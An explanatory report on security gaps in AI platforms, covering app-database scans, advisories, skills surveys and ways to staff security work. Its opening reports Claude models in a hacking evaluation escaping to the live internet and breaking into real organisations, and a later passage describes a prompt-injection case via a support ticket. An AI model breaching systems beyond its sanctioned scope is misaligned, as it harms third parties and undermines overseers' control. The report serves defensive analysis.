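Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into the computers of a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a specialist partner, built some of these exercises. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the machines were online, and in several runs Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

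Two companies shared responsibility for an environment that was supposed to be sealed, and neither knew that it could reach the internet. Someone could have found this out by trying to load any public website from one of the machines. Anthropic later judged the models' conduct misaligned, which is a separate issue from the security failure.

Anthropic says the incidents might have been prevented or found sooner if the companies had tested every route to the internet before the exercises began, watched the logs during them, or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic discovered the problem only in late July, when a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to search 141,006 past runs. The earliest incidents it found then dated from April, but in September it disclosed another from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The two affected organisations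 that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic and Irregular both had enough people who understand attacks, but as far as the published accounts show, nobody was responsible for proving before each test that the machines were offline. A company that brings in a specialist can have the same gap, because each side may trust the other's work without checking it. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

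### What the scans counted

Scans cover far more products than case studies do, but they find only mistakes that a program can detect from outside. Four scans from 2026 give usable counts. Antipov's *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (2026) describes how the security firm UpGuard examined websites that use Supabase. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) summarises the results of a study by Crissy Field, a Hamburg firm, of apps made with Lovable, which builds web apps from plain-language descriptions. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) covers a scan by the firm Claroc of apps made with the AI model Grok. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) covers a scan by Red Access that included several app builders.

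| Scan | Reported by | Examined | Open without a login | Signs of private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard, September | Antipov | About 300,000 domains that appear to use Supabase | 16,326 databases (5%) | 9,104 databases (3%) |
| Crissy Field, November | KIberblick | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 24,664 (71%) | 7,403 with email addresses (21%) |
| Claroc, November | KIberblick | 37,571 Grok apps | 35,578 (95%) | 650 to 800, estimated from a sample (2%) |
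| Red Access, May | Axios | 380,000 publicly accessible items | All of them, by selection | About 5,000 (1%) |

Most of these are apps that people built with the help of AI rather than products built around a model, and many contain no model. The counts still matter because teams building AI platforms use the same coding tools and database services, as Moltbook did.

UpGuard's researchers drew their sites from two public sources, the technology catalogue BuiltWith and Google's Chrome UX Report, according to *security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by the vendor Abbi Labs that also gives the figure of 9,104. For each site, they took the database's address and public key from the page's code and asked for a table called "users". If there was no such table, the error message sometimes suggested the name of another one. For most databases, the researchers looked at the structure and field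 names instead of downloading everything they could reach, and inferred from a field such as "email" or "date_of_birth" that the table held personal data.

UpGuard opened a few databases to check that the exposure was real. One belonged to a service for creators of adult content and held records for 65,467 users, some with payment details and data from identity documents. It also held more than 100,000 private messages. Another had almost 5,000 records of people planning to move to Canada, including 884 passwords in plain text. UpGuard notified the owners of the apps where it had confirmed a substantial exposure.

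The 5% figure may be too low or too high as an estimate of how many Supabase sites leak. UpGuard's test could miss a database with a closed "users" table and an open table of invoices, which would make the figure too low. It could also count a readable table that contains only test accounts, which would make the figure too high. Loupia (2026) writes in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that more than half of the open databases contained personal data, a stronger claim than field names alone can support.

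Crissy Field, which sells security reviews, found the Lovable apps it studied in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and recorded what each site's database sent to a visitor who had not logged in. The serious leaks it confirmed include a forum that exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages, and another source that exposed over 1,000 records with passport numbers. The researchers did not download complete databases, so the affected collections may be larger. They also warn that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of Lovable apps.

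Lovable called the problem industry-wide, and its documentation makes users responsible for the security of what they build. But Lovable's own AI platform has had a similar flaw. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a missing authorisation check in Lovable's API that let anyone with a free account obtain other people's source code and database credentials in as few as five requests. A researcher reported the flaw on 3 March 2026, and Lovable fixed it for new projects but not for existing ones. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Lovable denied there had been a data breach, and also mentions unclear documentation. Lovable's flaw resembles the one that exposed employees' search histories at McKinsey.

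### Public data and leaks

The proportion of "open" sites in the table ranges from 5% to 95%, mainly because the scans counted different things. Crissy Field's 71% includes sites that need to make some data public, such as online shops that send every visitor a product list from their database. UpGuard's scan requested a table of users, which few sites have any reason to publish. The samples also differed. Christopher Helm, for example, checked 670 German websites in May and found almost half of the Supabase databases open.

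Nearly all of the Grok apps in Claroc's scan opened without a login, but most were games, calculators or simple landing pages that their makers meant to be public. About one in ten contained internal or personal information. Some of that was serious, such as a list of more than 3,500 employees of a hospital group and an intensive care unit briefing with a patient's laboratory results.

A scan cannot show whether an owner meant to make an app public. Users publishing a Grok app can make it available to anyone with the link, to invited people only, or to nobody else, and according to Claroc, the first option was selected by default. Someone releasing a puzzle game to the public and a nurse sharing a briefing with three colleagues could both have accepted that default. Base44, one of the app builders in Red Access's scan, told Axios that the owners of two apps reported as exposed had deliberately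 made them public. Base44 and Lovable also complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to check its findings.

For the furniture shop, prices and photographs are public and orders are private, but customer reviews can contain both public and private data. The web page might show only a reviewer's first name and comment, but if the same database row contains an email address, a visitor who queries the table directly may get that too. Row-level security does not prevent this, because it controls access to whole rows and the shop wants everyone to see every review. The shop has to keep the addresses in another table or restrict access to that column. Crissy Field's count of sites that sent out email addresses probably includes such leaks, but it also includes test data and contact addresses that businesses want people to find.

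The Supabase key in Moltbook's page was public by design and would have been harmless with proper row-level security rules. Supabase also issues a service key that bypasses row-level security, so finding that key in a web page would be a leak even with those rules in place.

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN's researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. Such a gate makes visitors identify themselves before the web server answers. An endpoint without one may still ask for a login or a key inside the application, and some are presumably public demonstrations. The scan counted only endpoints that were reachable from the internet, so it doesn't show what share of all AI services lacks protection. An unprotected model can be a problem even if it holds no private data, since strangers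 can run it at the owner's expense.

A scan can also produce an alarming number by counting every flaw, however minor. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) lists 6,185 flaws, but half of them were of low severity or informational. It found a critical flaw in 173 of the apps, or 16%.

### Flaws in shared software

Published advisories show flaws that website scans miss. An advisory is a notice that a software package has a vulnerability, and it usually lists the version that fixes it. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched a year of GitHub advisories for terms connected with language models and found 295, covering 133 packages. They then checked by hand what each package was for. Of the 295 advisories, 226 concerned programs whose main purpose is to run or coordinate language models,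 and 35 concerned software with no real connection to language models.

Shifat and colleagues first looked at how the advisories classified the underlying mistakes, using a standard catalogue called Common Weakness Enumeration. Code injection was the most frequent, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation had 22 each. In unsafe deserialisation, a program rebuilds a stored object from untrusted data and may run code hidden inside it. There were 11 cases of SQL injection. They found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models.

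Two people then independently reclassified a random sample of 100 advisories, which excluded the unrelated software, using the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) list of ten risks to language-model applications. Their classifications agreed well. Forty-four advisories involved the supply chain, meaning models, tools or other components from outside. Twenty involved excessive agency, where a model has more power than it needs, and 18 involved prompt injection.

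Prompt injection usually appeared with other flaws. Of the 18 advisories, ten also involved unsafe handling of the model's output and ten also involved excessive agency. Seven involved both, so 13 involved at least one of the two. Typically, a tool runs the model's output as a command without checking it, the pattern Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found in web applications.

The researchers found no new kind of weakness partly because of where they looked. Maintainers publish an advisory when they have a defect in their code to report, and a new version of a package cannot stop a model from obeying planted text. The sample therefore probably under-represents prompt injection that needs no coding mistake. It probably also under-represents configuration errors in a single company's product, such as Moltbook's missing rules, because these belong to no shared package. The high figure for the supply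 chain is also unsurprising, because every item in the sample was a component that other developers install. The study does show that when AI software has a flaw its makers can fix, they can usually describe it in terms that a conventional security specialist already knows.

### Lack of skill, haste or unsafe defaults

None of these findings proves that a team lacked skill. Wiz traces the whole Moltbook exposure to a single configuration setting. Moltbook's founder may not have known about row-level security, may have known and meant to add it later, or may have accepted whatever his AI tool and Supabase set up. The quick repairs fit all three explanations, because someone can switch on a rule when told to without having understood why it mattered.

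Ignorance is an even weaker explanation for the flaws in Lilli. Most of its 200 or so endpoints required a login, so McKinsey's developers plainly knew how to add one. Price told The Stack that neither McKinsey's own tools nor outside penetration testers had caught the SQL injection in more than two years. If he is right, McKinsey paid for security expertise and still missed the flaw, perhaps because the endpoint was outside the testers' agreed scope or because they relied on scanners that check values and ignore field names.

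Specialists also make such mistakes, including Supabase, which knows more about database permissions than most companies. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase* describes a flaw that one of Anthropic's models found in Supabase's AI features. A request to the AI assistant named both an organisation and a project. The server looked up how much data the organisation had agreed to share with the AI, then let the assistant work on the project without checking that it belonged to that organisation. A member of two organisations could therefore name the one that shared more data and use the AI on the other's project.

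None of the scans compared AI-built apps with similar ones written by hand, so they can't show whether AI coding tools have made leaks more common. UpGuard does blame apps built by coding agents, Loupia reports, and Antipov gives a plausible explanation: an agent creates the tables, connects them to the page and gets the app working, but never sets limits for each type of user. A long list of leaking AI-built apps is not enough evidence on its own, because it may only reflect how much agents build. AI agents now create 60% of new Supabase databases, according to Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*. If agents had made 60% of all the databases and were exactly as careless as people, they would still be responsible for 60% of the open ones.

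Defaults clearly contributed in some cases, as with Grok's preselected sharing option. Supabase has since tightened its default settings for new projects, which suggests the company thought the old ones contributed too. But an unsafe default causes harm only if nobody on the team notices it, so a lack of skill may also be a cause.

Records from before a launch would help show whether haste or misunderstanding caused a flaw. If Moltbook's task list had scheduled an item such as "add access rules" for after launch, haste would be the likely explanation. A note that the database was safe because nobody knew the key would point to a misunderstanding. Outside researchers almost never see such records. They also publish mainly their successes, so readers can't tell how many platforms CodeWall or Wiz examined without finding a flaw.

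### Which skills come first

Whatever caused these flaws, somebody had to be able to notice them before launch. The table lists what would probably have revealed each one.

| Flaw | Where outsiders found it | A check that would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints without a login | Lilli | Send each endpoint a request without logging in |
| Field names pasted into SQL | Lilli | Have someone read the code who knows that parameters protect only values |
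| No row-level security | Moltbook and many Supabase sites | Try to read and change every table with the public key |
| No check on who owns a record | Lilli, Lovable, Supabase | Request one user's records from another user's account |
| Prompts that an intruder could rewrite | Lilli | Ask which accounts and programs can change the prompts |
| Test machines left online | Anthropic and Irregular | Try to load a public website from each machine |

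Only the check on prompts requires knowledge of language models. A team with nobody who has security experience therefore usually first lacks skills in conventional application security, which covers logins, permissions, database queries and configuration. Flaws in these areas are also cheap to exploit. Price put the cost of the attack on Lilli at $20 in AI model fees. The Claude models that escaped from Anthropic's tests got into real organisations through weak passwords, unauthenticated endpoints and SQL injection, without needing any complex vulnerability.

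These findings may be a poor guide to priorities, because outsiders find the flaws that are easy to look for. A program can request a table of users from 300,000 websites, but a person testing for prompt injection has to converse with each product, work out which tools it can call and judge whether the result did any harm. The scans therefore cannot show that prompt injection is rarer than missing access rules, and the Microsoft incident data mentioned earlier suggest that it is common.

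A stronger reason to put conventional security first is that it also limits the damage from prompt injection. Suppose the furniture shop has 20,000 customers, the database lets the assistant read every record, and a dishonest customer tries to make the assistant fetch everyone's address. If the trick works once in 50 attempts, the expected loss per attempt is 20,000 ÷ 50 = 400 addresses. A better filter that halves the success rate reduces this to 200. Row-level security that limits the assistant to the current customer's records reduces it to zero. The numbers are invented, but limiting access will usually reduce the loss more than moderately improving the model's resistance.

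The rule cannot help when the assistant needs wide access to do its job. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison discusses a scenario from the security firm General Analysis. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant connects to the database with the service key, which bypasses row-level security, and one of the tickets contains instructions from an attacker. Willison identifies a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. A conventional specialist would object to the service key, but might not realise that the assistant can follow instructions in a support ticket. If the developer needs to see all the tickets, the access to private data has to stay and the team must remove one of the other two elements, which requires someone who understands prompt injection.

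Protecting Lilli's prompts takes knowledge of both security and machine learning. A conventional reviewer knows how to stop a web endpoint from writing to a table, but may not realize that one small table of English instructions, in a database with millions of messages and files, controls every answer the assistant gives. D'Angelo recommends treating prompts, and the settings that decide which documents a model retrieves, as controlled configuration instead of ordinary data. The machine-learning team can tell the reviewer which tables hold them if someone brings the two groups together before launch.

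Some organisations should set different priorities. A bank whose security department already checks every login and query may lack only people who understand attacks on models. The same goes for a company whose model makes valuable decisions by itself, such as approving insurance claims from photographs, because an attacker can profit from misleading the model without breaking into anything. A team whose platform trains on users' text needs to understand data poisoning early, since removing bad data after training is hard. The furniture shop, which rents its model and lets it read customers' records and pay refunds, should start with someone who can test the database and the refund tool.

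## Measuring how much expertise a team lacks

The furniture shop may already employ someone who can test its database and refund tool. The shop needs to know whether that person has done this kind of work and has time for it before launch. It can't learn this from surveys, although companies that sell security services often quote them as evidence of a general shortage.

### What the 2026 surveys asked

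Pentera (2026) and HackerOne (2026) both sell security testing. Pentera asked security chiefs at large US companies what obstacles they faced, and HackerOne asked security leaders how many of their AI systems they tested. For the Linux Foundation's *2026 State of Tech Talent Report*, Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen (2026) asked people who hire and train IT staff to rate their own organisations. SANS, a training company, summarised its workforce survey in *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). It published a separate survey on AI in July (SANS, 2026). O'Reilly, a publisher that also sells training, surveyed security professionals in September. Loukides (2026) reported the results in *The State of AI Security*, and Markovic (2026) summarised them in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*.

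| Survey | Who answered | Question or measure | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentera | 300 senior IT and security executives at US firms with 3,000 or more staff | "What are your 2 biggest barriers to securing your AI ecosystem today?" | 50% picked lack of internal expertise | Pentera |
| HackerOne | 303 security leaders in six countries, at firms with revenue of $250 million or more | Share of AI systems formally tested | 66% test at least 61% of their systems | HackerOne |
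| Gerosa and colleagues | 400 people worldwide who hire or train IT staff | "Rate your organization's current capability in these areas for AI success" | 57% have a gap in AI security and risk management | Linux Foundation; sponsor KodeKloud, a training company |
| SANS, workforce | 947 people, 72% of them security leaders | Choice between "not having the right staff" and "not enough staff" | 60% chose the first | SANS |
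| SANS, AI | 536 practitioners and 57 security leaders | Whether AI had changed the team's training needs | 73% of practitioners said yes | 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and Wiz |
| O'Reilly, in Markovic | 209 security professionals | Main worries about AI | 11% worried about prompt injection | O'Reilly |

Pentera calls lack of expertise the "biggest barrier" for half of its respondents, but each of them had to pick two barriers. The percentages for all the options add up to 199, which is consistent with two answers each. The results therefore don't show how many respondents would have put expertise first. Nor is the 50% a count of companies with a skills gap, because a security chief who picked poor visibility and a lack of tools may also lack expertise.

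The Linux Foundation's question comes closer to measuring a gap, but its headline figure of 57% combines the 24% of respondents who reported a significant gap in AI security with the 34% who reported a minor one (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Gerosa and colleagues give a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points. That is correct for a random sample of 400, but they recruited respondents through the foundation's subscribers, social media and a paid panel, so the true uncertainty is larger.

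SANS asked companies to choose whether skills or headcount was the bigger problem. A company with no serious shortage of either still had to pick one or say it was unsure, and SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) generally leaves unsure answers out of its percentages. The 60% that chose skills therefore ranked them above headcount as a problem, but may not have had a serious skills shortage. In its announcement, SANS nevertheless said that these organisations' teams "lack the right skills".

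HackerOne measured testing rather than skills. Its "28-point AI Security Gap" is the percentage of leaders who run more AI systems than a year ago (94%) minus the percentage who test most of theirs (66%). The two figures come from different questions, so the difference isn't a percentage of any group. If only 66% of the organisations had added systems, the gap would be zero without anyone testing more. HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface* has a more useful definition, the share of organisations that test 60% of their AI systems or less, which is about a third.

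In that third, 89% of leaders reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. Williams (2026), in *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap*, turned this into a finding that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing. The original figure is also less striking than it looks, because 84% of all respondents reported an attack or vulnerability. The rate among organisations that test more must therefore be about

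(84 − 0.34 × 89) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 81%.

### Why the figures say little about one team

Published estimates of the skills gap vary widely. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,300 technology professionals, O'Reilly (2024) found that 33.9% reported a shortage of AI security skills. *How AI is reshaping the cybersecurity skills gap* (Mushegian, 2026) gives a figure of 94% from the security company Barracuda, but that covers cybersecurity skills gaps in general. Most of the difference probably comes from what each company counted as a gap.

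Most of these companies sell a remedy. HackerOne concludes that organisations need continuous testing, which it sells, and SANS recommends training. A commercial interest influences which questions a company asks and which result it puts in the headline, though it doesn't make an answer false. It can also affect press coverage. A Pentera director wrote The Hacker News article on the company's survey, as a note at the end discloses.

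The answers are also self-reported, and people in the same field can disagree about the facts. In its AI survey, SANS asked leaders and practitioners the same question, whether their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. Half of the leaders said yes, compared with 36% of the practitioners. SANS calls this a real difference in perception, but with only 57 leaders, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 28 percentage points. The two groups may also work for different organisations.

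Confidence is an even weaker guide when nobody has tested it. *Horizon3.ai Research Reveals Growing Divide Between Security Leaders and Practitioners* (2026) reports a survey of 750 people conducted for Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration tests. In the survey, 97% of security chiefs were confident that their endpoint protection, the software that watches staff computers and servers, would detect an attacker, but only 12% had tested it in the previous three months.

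The biggest problem with using these surveys to judge an AI platform team is that most respondents worked outside such teams. The first question on O'Reilly's form for its *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, probably the one behind these results, is whether cybersecurity is part of the respondent's job. Machine-learning engineers would often have to answer no. Security chiefs know what their own departments lack, but 67% of those in Pentera's survey had limited or no visibility into which AI systems their company was using, so they can hardly have known what the people building those systems could do. Interviews with machine-learning staff also found a separation between them and security staff.

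Even if the 50% figure were accurate, the furniture shop couldn't tell from it which half it was in. The shop is also probably much smaller than the companies that Pentera and HackerOne surveyed. It has to examine its own team to find out what expertise the team lacks.

### Listing skills and free hours

A skills inventory sets the security work that a launch needs against the people who can do it and the hours they have free. It works best as a list of tasks, because "security" is too broad for anyone to say honestly whether they can do it. The shop's list might look like this six weeks before launch, with invented figures:

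| Task | Hours needed | Who can do it | Usable hours before launch | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test logins and authorisation | 30 | Back-end developer | 12 | 18 |
| Test the database's access rules | 16 | The same developer | 0 | 16 |
| Read the code for injection flaws | 20 | Engineer in the security department | 0 | 20 |
| Try prompt injection against the refund tool | 40 | Nobody | 0 | 40 |
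| Check who can change the stored prompts | 4 | Machine-learning engineer | 10 | 0 |

The team is short of 94 of the 110 hours it needs, although it has people who can do four of the five tasks. The developer has 12 free hours, and the first task uses them all. The security engineer has 20 free hours, but only in the week after launch. Counting the developer's hours twice and ignoring the security engineer's dates would show a shortfall of only 62 hours. The machine-learning engineer has six spare hours but can't do the other tasks, so those hours don't reduce the shortfall.

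The entries in the third column need evidence. A manager can ask each person about the last flaw of this kind they found, how they found it and what happened next. Asking people to rate themselves from one to five would repeat the surveys' mistake. Someone who has taken a course but never found a flaw in a real system should be listed as a trainee, with a more experienced person to check their work. The developer who wrote the refund check should not be the only person who tests it, since they are likely to repeat any wrong assumption from the code in the test.

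Estimating the hours also takes experience. A team that has never tested for prompt injection may put down two hours because it assumes the work only involves typing a few rude messages into the chat box. The team could ask a specialist to check its task list and estimates, which is a much smaller job than a full review. The specialist may also notice missing tasks, which the inventory alone wouldn't show.

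### Reviewing an old design

The inventory records what people have done before. To test what they can do now, the company can give them the design of an older product they did not work on, with flaws already known from a penetration test or an incident. Someone outside the team first removes any mention of later fixes. Participants then get half a day to write down each flaw, how an attacker would use it, and what would stop the attack.

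These three parts deserve separate scores. An engineer who notices that every program shares a single database account but sees no danger in it needs to learn how attackers work. Another who understands the danger but proposes a new line in the system prompt as the remedy needs to learn which controls stop attacks.

The answer key will be incomplete, because it contains only the flaws that someone found. If the team reports a flaw that isn't in the key, an experienced reviewer should check it before marking it wrong. The exercise should also include a sound part of the design. Otherwise a team could score well by objecting to everything, and in an actual review its false alarms would make its real findings hard to spot.

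This exercise needs few resources and no running system, but it has the same limits as any design review. An older product may also contain no language model. The shop could instead draw up a design that includes one, using features of a published case, such as Lilli's writable prompts, provided nobody on the team recognises the case.

### Planting flaws in a test copy

A more direct test is to plant flaws in a copy of the platform and count how many the team finds. The copy should contain fake customers and a refund tool that moves no money. Someone outside the team adds the flaws, confirms that each can be exploited, and keeps the list private. The team gets the same time and tools, including any AI tools, that it would have for a real review. For comparison, an outside reviewer examines an identical copy on the same terms. Someone deletes both copies afterwards so that none of the planted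 code can reach the live site.

Suppose there are ten flaws, and the team finds three while the outside reviewer finds eight. The obvious estimates of their detection rates are 30% and 80%, but ten flaws are few and luck plays a large part. If a reviewer finds each flaw independently with probability p, the chance of finding exactly k of the ten is

P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws from ten. A 95% interval gives the range of values of p that fit the result reasonably well. For the team, the lower end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of finding three or more flaws, which is about 7%. The upper end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of finding three or fewer, which is about 65%. The same calculation for the reviewer gives 44% to 97%.

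The two intervals overlap between 44% and 65%, so the scores alone don't rule out equal skill. Comparing the results flaw by flaw gives more information, because both searched for the same ten. If the reviewer's eight include all three of the team's, there are five flaws that only the reviewer found. If the two were equally skilled, each of those five would have been just as likely to be found only by the team. The chance that the same one would find all five is then 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. This is fairly good evidence that the reviewer is better, but not proof.

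Using thirty flaws would give a clearer answer. With the same proportions, the team would find nine and the reviewer 24, and the intervals, about 15–49% and 61–92%, would no longer overlap. But planting thirty realistic flaws is a lot of work, and a small company will rarely need that much precision to decide whether to get help. A team that misses seven of ten flaws that a stranger could exploit probably needs help even if its true detection rate is 50%.

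The formula also assumes, often wrongly, that the flaws are independent. If four of the ten flaws involve missing row-level security rules, someone who has never heard of such rules will probably miss all four. The test then has fewer than ten separate questions, so the interval understates the real uncertainty. Choosing different kinds of flaw reduces this overlap. It also helps to record which flaws the team missed, which is often more useful than the total. A team that finds every authorisation flaw but no route for prompt injection should look for a different specialist from a team with the opposite result.

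The score can be misleading for several reasons. Reviewers who know to expect planted flaws search harder than usual, so the score probably overstates how well they do in routine work. The person who plants the flaws can use only kinds they know, and may share the team's blind spots. Planted flaws can also be easier or harder to find than real ones. The score is therefore better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real flaws remain at launch, which needs a separate calculation.

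### Signs that need no test

Some gaps are visible from the project's documents and a few conversations:

- An interface, database table or tool has no owner. The shop can ask who would repair the refund tool if it started paying strangers tonight. The answer should be a person's name, since "the security team" may not know that the tool exists.
- The launch plan has no date for a security review, or the date is so close to launch that nobody could repair what the review finds.
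- Nobody can produce a list of the platform's endpoints and say which of them work without a login.
- Nobody knows which database account the assistant uses or what that account can read.
- A limit on money or data exists only as a sentence in the system prompt.
- Two teams or companies each believe that the other has checked something, as happened with Anthropic's test machines.

AI security decisions often seem to lack a clear owner. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals by Zeltser and Sounil Yu. One in eight said that several leaders shared accountability for these decisions with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not yet settled who was accountable. Respondents in the second group were about twice as likely as those whose security chief was accountable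 to report no dedicated security control for any AI asset. The group was small, and neglect of security may explain both the missing owner and the missing controls, but a missing owner is still a useful warning sign.

Naming an owner for AI security is weak evidence that a team can do the work. Stephens notes in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't* that most organisations in HackerOne's survey had formally assigned responsibility for attacking and testing their AI systems, yet attacks and vulnerabilities were still widespread. The owner may have no time for the work or may never have tested an AI system, and the inventory would reveal either problem.

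Checking for these signs takes an afternoon, so the shop should do it before it pays anyone to plant flaws. If the launch plan leaves no time for repairs, the shop should change the plan first, because otherwise the team could find all ten flaws and still launch with them.

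## Hiring, training or borrowing security expertise

Six weeks before launch, the furniture shop is 94 hours short of the security work it needs, and none of its staff can test the refund tool for prompt injection. It could hire a specialist, embed a security engineer in the team, or train a developer as a security champion, who handles routine security questions and calls in specialists for the rest. It could also share a central review team with the company's other products or pay outside testers.

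| Option | First useful help | Time it takes from existing staff |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a specialist | 3 to 9 months | Interviews, then several weeks of explaining the product |
| Embed a security engineer | 1 to 3 weeks, if the company already employs one | Half or more of that engineer's week |
| Train a champion | 2 to 6 months | A few hours a month, plus several for each review |
| Share a central review team | Days to months, depending on the queue | Preparation by the team and reviewer days for every release |
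| Contract outside testers | 2 to 8 weeks | A few days to arrange access and answer questions, then repairs |

The waiting times are rough estimates, not research findings. They suggest that a company six weeks from launch can count only on people who already have the skills.

### How many developers can consult an expert

Many developers have none of these arrangements. *From Needs to Actions to Secure Apps?* (Weir, Hermann and Fahl) surveyed Android app developers in May 2019, inviting 55,000 and analysing about 330 responses. Only 17% had support from a professional security expert, 18% had a security champion, and 7% had both. A third of the experts belonged to the development team. The experts' most common job was penetration testing (44%), followed by design reviews (39%), audits (33%) and training (27%). More than half of the respondents worked alone, so the figures probably understate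 the support a company's AI team can get.

Developers who had the support of an expert or champion tended to make more use of five security practices, such as code review and threat assessment (the correlation was 0.56). But when Weir and colleagues scanned the respondents' apps, the apps from developers with this support had slightly more cryptography errors and no fewer flaws of other kinds. The researchers suggest that experts get teams to use more cryptography, which creates more chances to misuse it. Their tools also couldn't separate a developer's own code from the libraries it used. The scan therefore doesn't show whether the experts made the apps safer.

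### Hiring a specialist

A new specialist spends the first few weeks reading the platform's design, listing its endpoints and testing the parts that handle money or personal data. After that, a typical week might include a design discussion, several reviews of proposed changes and following up on overdue fixes. The company gets someone who knows the product and stays after launch, but hiring that person takes time. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says security professionals take much longer to hire than other technical staff.

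Competition for people who know both security and AI is growing. Employers in the G7 countries asked for AI skills in 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings, up from 14.2% a year earlier, according to an AI Workforce Consortium report summarised in SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). Roles with senior titles grew by 65% and junior roles by 5.9%. In a Cisco survey that SC Media also cites, employers most often struggled to find junior candidates with hands-on experience with AI agents (49%) or technical depth in cybersecurity (48%).

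These figures don't show how many employers want someone who can attack an AI platform. "AI skills" may mean using AI to sort through security alerts, and the leaders in the same report most often named AI-powered defence as their investment priority. Postings also list what employers ask for, which may be more than they would accept. Still, the figures suggest that the shop would face strong competition for a senior specialist. A junior specialist would need an experienced colleague to check their work, and the shop may not have one.

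A company without security experts also has trouble judging candidates. It could pay an outside reviewer to join the interviews, or pay each finalist to spend a few hours looking for security flaws planted in a test copy of its platform.

Even a good specialist can achieve little if the rest of the company doesn't change. For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts at 12 companies in Germany. They traced the companies' difficulties mainly to complexity, low security awareness and unsuitable processes, which a shortage of skilled staff made worse. If a company hires a specialist but leaves no time for repairs, the specialist will find more flaws, but they will go unfixed.

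### Embedding a security engineer in the team

An embedded security engineer comes from the company's security department and works with the product team for part of each week. They might start by reading the planned changes and picking out any that affect permissions. They could then spend a day writing an authorisation check with the developer responsible, and another day trying to bypass it. They can help sooner than a new hire because they already know the company's systems and whom to ask for access.

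Embedding can also settle who is responsible for security. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) recommends mixed teams when developers don't want to own security or nobody knows who owns it. The paper draws on practitioners' webinars, so its advice reflects experience rather than measured results. AWS suggests embedding as an alternative to champions for organisations where reporting lines and accountability matter most.

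The main limit on borrowing security engineers is how few there are. A security department with two engineers can't give ten product teams half a week each, and any team loses its engineer when a serious incident happens elsewhere. After months with a team, an engineer may also start to share its deadlines and assumptions, and may review designs they helped to write. Someone else should therefore review the riskiest parts before launch.

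The furniture shop's security engineer is free only after launch, so the shop would have to postpone the launch or some of the engineer's other work. Either would be quicker than finding someone new.

### Training security champions

AWS calls its champions Security Guardians, developers who volunteer for the role and keep their ordinary jobs. When their team starts designing a feature, they begin the threat model. Later they make sure the team builds the planned protections, help with security scans, and check the team's documents before a central security engineer does the final review.

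AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership* gives an average of 3.5 hours a month for the general duties of each Guardian, its term for a security champion, and about four hours for each review. If the review hours are additional, a champion who reviews three releases a month would need 3.5 + 3 × 4 = 15.5 hours, or about two working days. If the champion's manager doesn't free up that time, the champion will have to do the work in the evenings.

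AWS reports that its central reviews produced 22.5% fewer findings of medium or high severity and took 26.9% less time when Guardians were involved, but it does not explain how it made the comparison. Teams with a keen volunteer may already have been more careful. AWS also advises companies to consider starting with teams that already take security seriously, which would make almost any programme look effective. The drop in findings is still encouraging because an independent engineer counted them, rather than the Guardian.

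Results outside AWS look more mixed. In *Security Champions Without Support* (2023), Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues followed the appointment of champions in five development teams at a large e-commerce company. They assessed each team's security practices and held 15 interviews with champions and developers. The teams varied widely in how much they adopted the practices, and the champions differed in their knowledge and commitment. But the champions agreed that the company's security experts and managers gave them too little support.

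Security champions may not agree on what their role is. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects*, based on a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at a large Norwegian software house, describes notable differences in their motivations and tasks. Slides published by cryptovision (2025) list obstacles known from research, including conflicting responsibilities, a lack of suitable training and no way for champions to talk to each other. In the worst case, the role exists in name only. OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* describes a company that labelled employees as champions to show stakeholders progress but gave them no training, time or budget.

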